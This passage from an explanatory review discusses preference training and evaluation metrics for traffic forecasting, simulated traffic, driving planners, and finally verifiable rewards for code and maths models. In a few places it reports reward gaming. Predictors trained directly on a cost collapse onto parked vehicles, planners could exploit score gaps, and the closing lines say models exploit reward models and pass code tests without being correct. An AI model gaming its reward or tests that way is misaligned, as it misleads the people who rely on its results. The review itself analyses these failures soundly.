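| B | 2.5 m | 4 m | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6.0 m | 9 m | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Adding the collision term changes the order from A, B, C to B, C, A, so a future 6 metres from the recorded one ranks above a future 1 metre from it. Even a closest approach of 0.99 metres would add 10 to the cost.

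The penalty averages only over close contacts, so an additional mild contact can lower it. If two other cars in future A also passed within 0.9 metres of each other at one time step, R would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and the cost from 401 to 251. This effect can change the ranking only among futures that already contain collisions.

### Training on the whole ranking

The team adapted SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. DPO learns from pairs, but the adapted loss uses the order of all K futures. It relies on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K futures, then the best of the rest, and so on.

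L = −E [ log Πₖ exp(β log π(y₍ₖ₎|x) + kγ) / Σⱼ₌ₖ…K exp(β log π(y₍ⱼ₎|x) + jγ) ]

Here y₍₁₎ is the future with the lowest cost, y₍₂₎ the next, and π(y|x) the probability that the predictor gives to future y in scene x. The margin γ gives lower-ranked futures a larger bonus, so the predictor has to give better futures much higher probabilities to overcome it. For QCNet, one of the predictors, β was 2 and γ was 5. The loss then treats two neighbours in the ranking as tied until the better one is e^(5/2), or about 12, times as probable. In the example above, B would have a probability of 92% at that point, C 7.5% and A 0.6%.

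Training works as follows:

1. The predictor outputs K paths for each road user, with probabilities.
2. The program combines everyone's most probable path into the first joint future, everyone's second most probable path into the second, and so on. It calculates each future's probability from the average of its paths' scores.
3. The cost ranks the joint futures.
4. The loss updates the predictor, which then produces new futures for the next round.

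Most predictors can't calculate the probability of a path supplied to them, so the team could not store a fixed set of ranked futures. The rankings therefore always cover what the current model produces, which is an advantage because fixed preference pairs can go out of date as a model changes.

Azevedo and colleagues trained only on scenes where road users came within 1 metre of each other in a predicted future, or where the highest and lowest scores of the predicted futures differed by more than a set amount. If all futures score nearly the same, their order is mostly noise. The selected scenes made up about 15% of the training data, and the predictors were trained on them for five passes.

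### Fewer collisions and slightly larger errors

The team tested four predictors on three public collections of recorded traffic: Argoverse 2, Interaction and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. QCNet and FJMP-Marginal predict each road user separately, while FJMP-Joint and BeTop are joint predictors. A future counted as containing a collision if two road users came within 1 metre of each other at any time step. The team measured the share of such futures in two ways:

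SCR = (1/K) Σₖ 1[cₖ > 0]

pSCR = Σₖ π(yₖ|x) 1[cₖ > 0]

cₖ is the number of collisions in future k, and the bracketed term is 1 if there are any and 0 otherwise. SCR counts every future equally, while pSCR weights them by probability. The table shows values before and after training, with both rates per 1,000.

| Predictor and dataset | SCR | pSCR | MinJointFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, Argoverse 2 | 8.64 → 6.29 | 2.86 → 1.23 | 1.366 → 1.375 m |
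| FJMP-Marginal, Argoverse 2 | 28.43 → 26.52 | 25.43 → 14.29 | 2.128 → 2.199 m |
| FJMP-Joint, Argoverse 2 | 25.34 → 25.20 | 29.40 → 27.83 | 2.013 → 2.020 m |
| FJMP-Marginal, Interaction | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.616 → 0.617 m |
| FJMP-Joint, Interaction | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.633 → 0.745 m |
| BeTop, Waymo | 12.81 → 8.14 | 11.55 → 7.24 | 4.153 → 4.453 m |

QCNet had the best result, with a 57% fall in its probability-weighted collision rate and a rise of less than 1% in its error. For BeTop, SCR fell by 36% and the error rose by 7%, or 30 centimetres at the end of an eight-second forecast. The paper reports a 9% rise in error for FJMP-Marginal on Argoverse 2, but the rise calculated from its own values is about 3%.

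Training was a bad tradeoff for FJMP-Joint on Interaction because only about one in 10,000 of its predicted futures contained a collision before training. Training reduced that rate by about 14%, based on the table's rounded values, and increased the error by almost 18%.

Azevedo and colleagues blame the weaker results for both FJMP models on mode collapse, where a model's six predicted futures are nearly the same. If all of a car's predicted paths lead to the same place, changing their probabilities can't prevent a collision there. When they had QCNet predict 15 futures and kept the six most probable, SCR fell by 64% instead of 27%. FJMP-Marginal also improved more on Argoverse 2 scenes with a lot of interaction, where SCR fell by 29% and pSCR by 56%.

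The results depend heavily on the margin. The next table is for QCNet with six futures.

| Margin γ | SCR | pSCR | MinJointFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.64 | 2.86 | 1.366 m |
| 0 | 28.75 | 16.52 | 1.741 m |
| 2 | 9.87 | 2.07 | 1.373 m |
| 5 | 6.29 | 1.23 | 1.375 m |
| 7 | 5.92 | 0.81 | 1.401 m |
| 10 | 5.41 | 0.87 | 1.450 m |

Without a margin, training on the same rankings more than tripled the share of predicted futures with collisions. Larger margins generally reduced collisions but increased errors, so a developer has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

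### How much the collision penalty contributed

The team also trained QCNet with λ set to 0, so that only displacement decided the order. SCR fell to 6.02, slightly lower than with the collision penalty, and pSCR fell to 1.30, slightly higher than with the penalty. The error was 1.381 metres. This comparison lists an error of 1.366 metres for the version with the penalty, the same as before training, but the team's other tables give 1.375 for the same settings. If 1.375 is right, the error was only 6 millimetres lower with the penalty.

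Nearly all of QCNet's improvement therefore came from the displacement half of the cost. This makes sense because recorded traffic contains very few collisions, so predicted futures close to the recording rarely contain them either. Weng and colleagues' result with pedestrians, where training on joint displacement reduced collisions, is consistent with this.

Some of the improvement came from combining paths differently. A car's second most probable path belongs to the second joint future, but moves to the first if training makes it the most probable. Two paths that used to collide can therefore end up in different futures without changing shape. *BEVTraj* (2025) used a simple processing step, with no extra training, to assemble separately predicted paths into six joint futures. It reported low collision rates, but cautions that this step doesn't replace joint training or tests of the complete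 driving system. Azevedo and colleagues did not compare their method with such a step, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires preference training.

### Why training on the cost itself failed

The cost is differentiable, so a program can calculate how moving each predicted point would change it. A developer could therefore skip the ranking and adjust the predictor to lower the cost directly. When Azevedo and colleagues tried this as a separate training stage, the predicted paths collapsed onto the vehicles.

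The paper doesn't explain the collapse in detail, but the formula suggests a reason. Vehicles that never move don't collide, and with λ at 1,000 a tiny reduction in the collision penalty outweighs several metres of displacement error. Direct training can exploit this because it changes the predicted positions themselves.

The ranking loss contains only the probabilities of futures that the predictor has already produced. Moving a point in a path doesn't reduce this loss directly, so the main way to lower it is to give better futures more probability. The loss uses only the order of the costs, so future A in the example ranks last whether its cost is 401 or 4,001. Ignoring the size of a gap, as DPO does, wastes information in other settings, but it is an advantage here because the costs are only meaningful as an order. The paths still change somewhat because the same network produces both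 paths and probabilities, and this probably explains part of the increase in error.

### One half of the cost needs hindsight

avgFDE needs the recorded future as its reference, so it works on driving logs but not on the road. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their training method would also accept metrics that don't need the recorded future.

The collision penalty compares predicted vehicles only with each other, so a car could calculate it while driving and discard futures in which vehicles collide. It can't replace the displacement term, though, because a forecast in which every vehicle stays parked would get a perfect score.

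A 1-metre rule is also crude. Azevedo and colleagues represent each road user by a single point. A typical car is about 1.8 metres wide, so two cars side by side with those points 1.5 metres apart would overlap, yet they would not count as a collision under the rule, while two pedestrians walking arm in arm would. *BEVTraj* reports a second measure that requires two road users to be within 1.6 metres of each other for two consecutive time steps, and Weng and colleagues used 0.2 metres for pedestrians. Collision rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

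A more serious problem is that real vehicles sometimes collide. Azevedo and colleagues treat any future with a collision as worse than one without. That is nearly always right in ordinary traffic, but if the car ahead is about to hit a cyclist, the correct forecast contains a collision and the formula ranks it last. A predictor trained on such rankings could become worse at warning the planner about an accident. The benchmarks would hardly show this because they contain so few accidents.

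### Whether such a ranking needs people

Azevedo and colleagues argue that judging a forecast is straightforward because a program can detect collisions and large deviations from the recording. They collected no human preferences, so their study can't show how often people would agree with the ranking. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) found that a rule putting safety first matched 124 of 146 human votes in a small survey. That survey was about paths for the self-driving car itself, which is a different task from forecasting other people's movements.

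A good argument for leaving out human annotators is that a forecast is supposed to match what happens, and a recording shows what happened more reliably than an annotator could guess it. In summarization or chat, by contrast, the reader's judgement is much closer to being the goal.

A recording shows only one outcome, which weakens this argument. If the merging car pushed in, a future in which it waits gets a high displacement error, even if half of all drivers would have waited. A person could recognize both futures as plausible. Over many scenes these cases should partly balance out, but the margin still pushes the predictor towards overconfidence. With QCNet's settings, if six futures were spaced at the point where the loss treats neighbours as tied, the last would be about 270,000 times less probable than the first. Training need not produce such extreme ratios, but a planner that relies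 on the probabilities could give too little weight to an unusual and dangerous move. SCR and MinJointFDE don't measure whether the probabilities are realistic, and pSCR can improve just because the predictor becomes more certain of a safe future.

The evaluation is also circular, because the main results show fewer collisions after training on a ranking that penalizes collisions. A translation system's high score on the metric used to train it has the same problem. The run without the penalty is better evidence, because SCR fell by 30% even though the ranking ignored collisions. Collisions may still have helped determine which scenes the team trained on.

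### Better forecasts and better driving

Azevedo and colleagues did not connect their predictors to a planner, so they did not test whether safer forecasts lead to safer driving, as one would expect. Other studies suggest that this can't be assumed.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran several predictors in a driving simulator on 50 scenes in which the car had to interact with others. They paired each predictor with two planners, one that considered only the most probable future and one that prepared for several at once. MTR-Mini, a small version of an existing predictor, ranked fifth for accuracy but drove best with the second, more cautious planner. It collided in 2% of scenes, compared with 8% for the full-size model, but with only 50 scenes that is one collision scene versus four.

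The planner mattered at least as much as the forecast. Even when given the true future movements of all other road users, the simple planner had a collision rate of 12% and the cautious one 2%. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car, which may have caused some of these collisions. The simple planner also did badly with predictors whose forecasts jumped between futures from one moment to the next. Benchmarks don't detect this fault because they test only one forecast per scene.

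In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested predictors in 9,059 scenes and found that displacement error correlated only weakly with driving performance, which they scored on safety, comfort and travel time. Smaller errors went with slightly worse driving. They calculated this across scenes for one predictor at a time, so differences between the scenes may explain part of the correlation.

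Da and colleagues argue that accuracy matters most in simple traffic, and that in critical scenes a predictor should cover a wide range of possible movements. Their own measure shifts weight from accuracy to diversity as a scene becomes more critical. Its correlations with driving performance were still low, at 0.18 to 0.27, but had the right sign for all three predictors. Their argument is a reason for caution about Azevedo's method, because a ranking based on a single recorded outcome penalizes the diversity they consider useful in dangerous situations.

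*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) likewise reports that displacement errors are limited indicators of the added danger people see in the paths a self-driving system plans for itself.

### Ranking simulated traffic by similarity to human driving

Developers also need realistic simulated traffic to test their cars in. Tian and Goel (2025) introduced DPA-OMF in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*. The method ranks simulations by how closely they resemble recorded human driving, but compares behaviour rather than positions alone.

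The model produced 64 simulations of each recorded scene. For every road user at each time step, the team measured five features: whether it collided, its distance to the road's edge, its clearance to others, its control effort (a measure of comfort) and its speed. They then calculated how much these features would have to change to match the recording, using optimal transport, which can match moments even if they happen at slightly different times. The team labeled the 16 closest simulations as chosen and the 16 furthest as rejected, then trained on these pairs with a method similar to DPO.

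The table compares this with ranking by ADE. Realism is the official score of a Waymo simulation challenge, and higher is better.

| Training | Realism | Best displacement error among the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by ADE | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Pairs ranked by collision status only | 0.724 | 1.527 |
| Pairs ranked by all five features | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Ranking by ADE reduced displacement error but made the traffic less realistic. This does not necessarily contradict Azevedo's result, in which displacement accounted for most of the improvement, because the two teams measured different things. The part of the realism score that covers interactions between road users rose slightly with ADE, from 0.778 to 0.780. The loss came mainly from the part that covers speed and acceleration, which fell from 0.417 to 0.393. Ranking by displacement may therefore reduce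 conflicts between vehicles while making their movements less natural.

The improvement from the five features is circular in the same way as the collision results, because the realism score also uses these features. Tian and Goel point out that the ranking measures how close one simulation is to the recording, while the realism score measures how probable the recording is given 32 simulations. Still, a fault that affects none of the five features would not show up in either.

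Tian and Goel also tried an apparently simpler approach, using the recording as the chosen output and the model's simulations as the rejected ones. Realism stayed almost unchanged at 0.720. In a separate test, a program trained to tell recordings from simulations had learned to favor smooth paths. It gave a smooth simulation in which vehicles got stuck on the road an 88% chance of being preferred, and a more human-like one with slight zigzags a 19% chance. If the chosen and rejected outputs come from different sources, a model can learn to recognize the source instead of the quality. Ranking a model's own outputs, as both teams did, avoids this problem.

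The number of rankings also mattered. With an average of half a ranking per training scene, the model changed a lot and got worse. Performance improved as the number rose to 16 per scene, but training too far from the starting model still reduced realism, as happens when language models are over-optimized.

Tian and Goel had five participants rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism, but only to measure how long it took. The participants needed 0.7 seconds on average for a scene with one road user and 42.1 seconds for a scene with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person working at that rate would need about 633 days to label the training data. They did not report how often the participants agreed with the automatic ranking, although these 500 pairs could have provided a first test of that agreement. They concede that a better score doesn't always mean people would prefer the simulation.

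### Metrics that reward opposite forecasts

Even without human preferences, a developer must choose which metric defines a good forecast. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) shows that the two leading benchmarks encourage conflicting behaviour. Argoverse 2 mainly uses a measure based on minFDE, which improves if any one of the six predicted endpoints is very close to the recorded one. Waymo's main measure, soft mAP, rewards a confident prediction within a window around the recorded endpoint but gives no credit for extra predictions in the same window.

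Suppose a car will probably go straight but may turn left. To lower minFDE, a predictor should place several endpoints close together on the road ahead, so that one may match the exact distance travelled. To raise soft mAP, it should place fewer endpoints there and also cover the left turn. Training on a preference ranking based on either metric would push the predictor towards the placement that improves that metric.

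Knoche and colleagues propose training a predictor only to give the recorded future a high probability, and choosing its six outputs afterward. Their program draws many samples from the predicted probabilities, treats each one as if it were the true future, and looks for the six endpoints with the best average score on a given metric across the samples. The table compares two ways of choosing outputs from the same trained model.

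| Outputs chosen for | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate (lower is better) | minFDE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering windows | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.328 m |
| Small distance | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.030 m |

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no predicted endpoint fell inside the window. Each version beat the best published results on its target metrics, but outputs chosen for soft mAP did badly on minFDE, and vice versa. A comparison on one of these scores therefore shows little about how well the model has learned to predict traffic. Training on an objective close to minFDE gave the lowest minFDE when the researchers used the model's outputs directly. Once they added the selection step, the model trained on probabilities did better on minFDE too.

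The selection step works like MBR decoding in translation, where a model's other outputs are used in place of a missing reference. This lets a metric that is normally calculated from the recorded outcome be used before the outcome is known, provided that the predicted probabilities are realistic. QCNet's were not, and choosing its outputs for a small distance made its minFDE much worse. In principle, a car could rank joint futures, which cover several road users at once, in the same way by their expected displacement error while driving. But Knoche and colleagues tested only forecasts for individual road users on Waymo data, did not try to make the calculation fast enough for a car, and leave joint forecasts to future work.

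## Driving plans judged by formulas and by human raters

A forecast of other people's driving has one correct answer, which a recording shows a few seconds later, but a plan for the car's own path may have several. If a van blocks the lane, the car can wait behind it or pull out around it. Both may be sensible, but displacement error penalizes whichever one the driver didn't choose. The recording also can't show how a different path would have ended, because other road users might have reacted to it.

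### The NAVSIM driving score

NAVSIM is a benchmark from 2024 that replays recorded traffic, moves the car along its planned path for about four seconds and checks the result against a set of rules. Other road users keep to their recorded paths and don't react to the car. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give the formula for the extended version of the score:

Score = Πₘ sₘ × ( Σₙ wₙ sₙ / Σₙ wₙ )

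Each s is a result between 0 and 1. The product covers four checks: whether the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. A 0 on any of these makes the whole score 0. The second part is an average, weighted by w, of the time left before a possible collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

The rules use fixed thresholds. The lane-keeping score drops to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. The progress score is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a standard rule-based planner would cover, capped at 1.

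The formula requires data on where everyone else went, but it doesn't compare the plan with the path the car took. It therefore works on recordings, while a car on the road could apply it only to forecasts of others' movements.

Trained human drivers fall short of full marks, averaging 0.90 on the test scenes, with 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress. In the low-scoring scenes, Song and colleagues found drivers who had moved over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowed down out of caution. Planners can earn the points such drivers lose. In *NTR*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that their planner scores 90.8 for progress and the human driver 87.5, although the driver scores higher overall on the original version of the formula, with 94.8 out of 100 to the planner's 94.1.

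*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why the self-driving car company Waymo wanted a different metric for rare and dangerous situations. To compute the NAVSIM score, someone must first mark the positions and later movements of all road users, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. The score also heavily penalizes leaving the road, even when that is a reasonable way to avoid an accident. A car that swerves onto the verge to miss a falling scooter could get a 0, the same score as if it had hit the scooter.

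These faults matter more once developers train on such rules. *DriveDPO* (2025) trained a planner using rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving, and the planner scored 90.0 on NAVSIM. If the rules always penalize leaving the road, a planner trained on them could become less likely to swerve off it when that is the safest option.

### Three rated paths for each scene

Waymo's alternative starts with human ratings. Its WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, with hazards such as debris, cyclists losing control and vehicles cutting in. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic filter kept about 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%.

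For each scene, raters picked the earliest moment when the problem was visible in the camera images. An existing model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and a program narrowed them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters chose three of these, including at least one good one, and scored each from 0 to 10.

Every path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a safety problem, a slow reaction or a breach of traffic law, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters could deduct more if a path had several faults. Taken literally, this scheme gives a path whose only fault is a collision 8 points, which is above the 6 that Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe path. Raters may have been stricter in practice. They could also check each path against what other road users did next, information the car could not have had.

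The Rater Feedback Score compares a new plan with the three rated paths:

1. Measure how far the plan is from each rated path after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds, both sideways and along the road.
2. Divide each distance by a tolerance. After 3 seconds the tolerances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road, and after 5 seconds they are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink at speeds below 11 metres per second, down to half their size.
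3. Call the larger of the two results q. If q is 1 or less, the plan is inside the tolerance region and gets that path's full rating. Otherwise, multiply the rating by 0.1^(q − 1).
4. Keep the highest of the three values at each of the two moments.
5. Average the two moments, and raise any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second approaches a van that is blocking its lane, and the car's software plans to drive around the van. The ratings and distances in this example are invented.

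| Rated path | Rating | Distance from plan after 3 s (sideways, along) | Points | Distance from plan after 5 s (sideways, along) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the van with a wide gap | 10 | 0.8 m, 2 m | 10 | 2.7 m, 3.6 m | 3.2 |
| Passes the van with a narrow gap | 5 | 0.9 m, 2 m | 5 | 1.2 m, 3.6 m | 5 |
| Stops behind the van | 7 | 2 m, 18 m | 0 | 2 m, 42 m | 0 |

After 3 seconds, the plan is within the tolerance of the best path and gets 10 points. After 5 seconds, it is 2.7 metres to the side of that path, or 1.5 times the tolerance, so that path gives it only 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2 points. The narrow-gap path gives it 5 points, and the higher score is used. The final score is the average of 10 and 5, which is 7.5.

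The Rater Feedback Score is an automatic metric that compares a new plan with three reference paths per scene. Human raters graded those paths before the plan existed, and no one rates the plan itself. Developers can therefore score any number of plans for these scenes without paying raters again, but they can't use the score on the road, where no one has rated any paths.

Waymo tested the metric by improving a planner in ways that should help in rare situations. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on WOD-E2E, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the planner sampled several answers. The team expected these gains, but new human ratings of the same plans would be stronger evidence for the metric.

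### Plans that no rater saw

A plan far from all three rated paths gets the minimum of 4, whatever its quality. In one of Waymo's examples, the raters scored paths that stayed in the lane and paths that changed lanes, and the new plan drove fast through the area between them. In another, the plan turned right when all three rated paths turned left. Both plans got 4. A plan that passed an obstacle safely, but by a route far from all three rated paths, would also get 4.

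Scores fall to this minimum quickly as a plan moves away from a rated path. A plan that is 1.4 times the tolerance away from a path rated 10 scores only 4. After 5 seconds at normal speed, that is about 2.5 metres sideways. A plan that exactly copies a path rated 2 also scores 4, so the score doesn't separate the worst plans from those that are just unlike any rated path.

The score can also be too generous. After 5 seconds, a plan can be 1.7 metres to the side of a path rated 10 and lose no points, even if there is a parked car in that spot. The formula uses only the positions after 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan that hits a cyclist after 1.5 seconds can still get full marks.

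Training on the score could teach a planner to exploit these gaps. Waymo reports that the planner Poutine, which used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, had a test-set score of 7.986, while AutoVLA, which used displacement error as its reward, had 7.556. Waymo concludes that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the evaluation metric. But this evidence is circular, because Poutine was evaluated on the same score it was trained to maximize. The two planners also had different training data.

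### Opposite rankings by rater score and displacement error

The Rater Feedback Score and displacement error can rank the same planners in opposite orders. The table shows published results on the WOD-E2E test set, including those collected in *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | Rater Feedback Score (higher is better) | Average displacement error over 5 s (lower is better) | Figures from |
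|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VLA | 7.165 | 4.15 m | Tang and colleagues |
| AutoVLA | 6.938 | 3.59 m | Tang and colleagues |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.96 m | Li, Sun and colleagues |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m | Li, Sun and colleagues |

In the first two rows, Dream-VLA has a higher rater score than AutoVLA, but its error is more than half a metre larger. The metrics no longer disagree if one uses the AutoVLA result in the third row, which matches the score in Waymo's paper and beats Dream-VLA on both metrics. FROST-Drive is a stronger example of disagreement because it has a clearly higher rater score than either AutoVLA entry but a larger error than the better one.

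Waymo compared 19 submissions and found only a mild tendency for planners with smaller errors to have higher rater scores. This alone doesn't prove that the rater score is closer to what people want, since nobody rated the submitted plans themselves.

### A safety-first rule and 146 votes

Pohl and colleagues tested a simpler rule that uses only the objects and map areas a car's sensors detect, so it could run during a drive. The rule compares two paths and picks the one with the smaller penalty for collisions and driving on walkways. If the penalties are equal, it picks the path that ends closer to the target. If those distances are also equal, it picks the shorter path. It treats all other road users as stationary.

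The rule matched 124 (84.9%) of the 146 votes by 21 participants. Choosing the shorter path matched only 38.0% of them, because the shorter path often hit someone, crossed a walkway or ended farther from the target.

Those votes cover only seven pairs of paths, which the researchers designed themselves. In all seven, the rule picked the path that most participants preferred, so no rule that picks one path per pair could have matched more than 124 votes. The remaining 22 votes reflect disagreement among the participants. In one pair, 7 of 20 people preferred a path that hit a cyclist, and the researchers suspect the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified drawing.

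The survey also doesn't show whether safety should come first. Putting distance to the target ahead of safety gives the same 84.9%, because none of the seven pairs required a choice between a safer path and one that ended closer to the target. A test of this would need to include conflicts such as leaving the road to avoid an accident.

### DriveJudge and the choice of rules

Song and colleagues built a larger test from NAVSIM scenes in which the human driver scored poorly on lane keeping or progress, or in which an alternative path traded one for the other. Each pair contains the driver's path and one alternative. The paper's main author alone labelled all 1,166 test pairs. The extended NAVSIM score agreed with only 41.4% of these labels, but the team had chosen scenes where it was likely to fail.

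The team also trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to pick the better path. It agreed with 76.0% of the labels. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 pairs, so someone who knew which path that was and always chose it would have matched 78.2% of the labels.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the NAVSIM rules but uses a vision-language model to decide which ones apply. The model receives camera images and an overhead view, then marks each of seven rules as useful or questionable. A program calculates the score from the useful ones. For example, if a car has to cross a lane line to get past roadworks, the model can exclude the lane-keeping rule.

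DriveJudge can also switch off the rule against leaving the drivable area, which addresses one of Waymo's objections. It still needs the positions of other road users, so it doesn't address the other objection. It also creates a new risk, because the formula lets the model switch off the collision rule, even though the model's instructions describe collisions as always critical.

| Method | Agreement with the labels on 862 pairs |
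|---|---|
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% |
| Extended NAVSIM score | 56.5% |
| Distance to the recorded path | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic model | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 82.8% |

With 862 pairs, DriveJudge's figure has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so its lead is too large to be chance. The labels are a bigger source of doubt. Sun and colleagues started with Song's 1,166 pairs and removed those they considered ambiguous, leaving 862. They write that GPT-4 made the labels and people checked them, but Song's team describes a single human annotator. Song's team is probably right, since it created the dataset.

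Removing the ambiguous pairs may also have made the test easier. The recorded path is always at distance zero from itself, so the 70.5% in the table is the share of pairs in which it is labelled as preferred, or 608 pairs. Before the removal, there were 912 such pairs. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the recorded path in all 304 removed pairs.

That is the same as the number of pairs in which the two paths differed only in progress and the annotator preferred the slower, recorded one. If Sun and colleagues removed those pairs, the faster path is correct in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. A model could learn to pick the faster path without judging whether caution was appropriate. The matching numbers don't prove that this happened, but they are a good reason to repeat the test on new pairs.

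Much of DriveJudge's agreement came from training on similar pairs. Reinforcement learning on them raised a smaller version's agreement from 58.8% to 80.6%. Song's team assumed that the recorded path was better where lane keeping conflicted with progress and used GPT-5 to label the rest, so people did not label the training pairs individually.

A second test is more convincing because its labels came from human annotators, who watched clips of human driving and judged whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. On 1,083 test clips, DriveJudge gave a reasonable clip a higher score than an unreasonable one 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the extended NAVSIM score. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested whether a planner trained on DriveJudge's scores drives better.

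### Training on paths chosen by Gemini

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), a mostly Waymo-based team, used a vision-language model's choices to further train a planner they had already trained on recorded driving. The planner proposed 12 paths for each WOD-E2E scene. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received camera images, overhead drawings of the paths, and the car's speed and route. It described the scene and its hazards step by step, then picked one path. Pairing this path with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs per scene for DPO.

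The paths Gemini picked were only slightly better than the planner's most probable paths, with an average Rater Feedback Score of 7.30 compared with 7.23. The difference in displacement error was clearer, at 2.95 metres for Gemini's picks and 3.19 for the planner's. In this study, displacement error is the distance from the path that human raters scored highest, not the one the car drove.

The next table shows what happened after training. The dataset has 2,037 training scenes and 479 validation scenes.

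| Extra training | Rater Feedback Score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO on human-rated pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on Gemini's pairs alone improved the rater score slightly but made displacement error much worse. Imitating the path that people had rated highest worked better on both measures. Combining the two gave the best rater score, so this planner still depended on human ratings.

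Training on Gemini's preference pairs led to a higher Rater Feedback Score than training on human-rated pairs, but also to a larger displacement error. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's pairs were more informative, since Gemini's choices gave 11 pairs per scene and human ratings gave at most three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better than people do. To test that, the team would have to use the same number of pairs from each source. They would also have to ask raters to judge the resulting plans, because the Rater Feedback Score gives 4 points both to a dangerous plan and to a good one that no rater anticipated.

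## Program code judged by tests and by reviewers

Running a piece of code shows at once what it does. A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. For a function that sorts numbers, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. Most projects have a collection of these tests, called a test suite, which developers run whenever they change the code.

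A test suite can also score code from a language model. Unlike BLEU, it accepts any solution that gives the right results, no matter how different it looks from the original. But project maintainers also want code that others can read and modify, and tests rarely check for that.

### Rewards computed by a program

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for training a language model on automatic checks of correctness. The method replaces the reward model with a function v and maximizes this quantity:

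E [ v(x, y) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

v(x, y) is the result of checking output y for input x, typically 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀, with KL standing for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For code, the program that computes v runs tests. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with a known one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes such checks as a replacement for pairwise human preferences, since a developer needs neither preference labels nor a reward model.

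The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that many tasks are also easier to check than to demonstrate. Teaching a model by imitation requires a full written solution to every problem, while RLVR requires only the final answer, which the model learns to reach by trial and error.

This made RLVR central to training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero without worked solutions, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

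For their general assistant, DeepSeek-R1, the team added supervised fine-tuning on other kinds of text and a last stage of reinforcement learning that used a reward model to make answers more helpful and less harmful. In the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are the tests in which a judge model compares chat answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
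| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, program-computed rewards only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 before the last stage | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage barely changed the mathematics and code scores but raised AlpacaEval by 25 points and Arena-Hard by 17. Rewards for correct answers had made the model strong at mathematics, but its chat answers still needed a different kind of training.

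Another reason DeepSeek preferred program-computed rewards where it could use them was that models tend to exploit learned reward models in large-scale training, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the earlier preprint. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of RLVR. It lists only one way RLVR can fail, when a model finds outputs that pass the check without being correct. This failure has turned out to be common for code.

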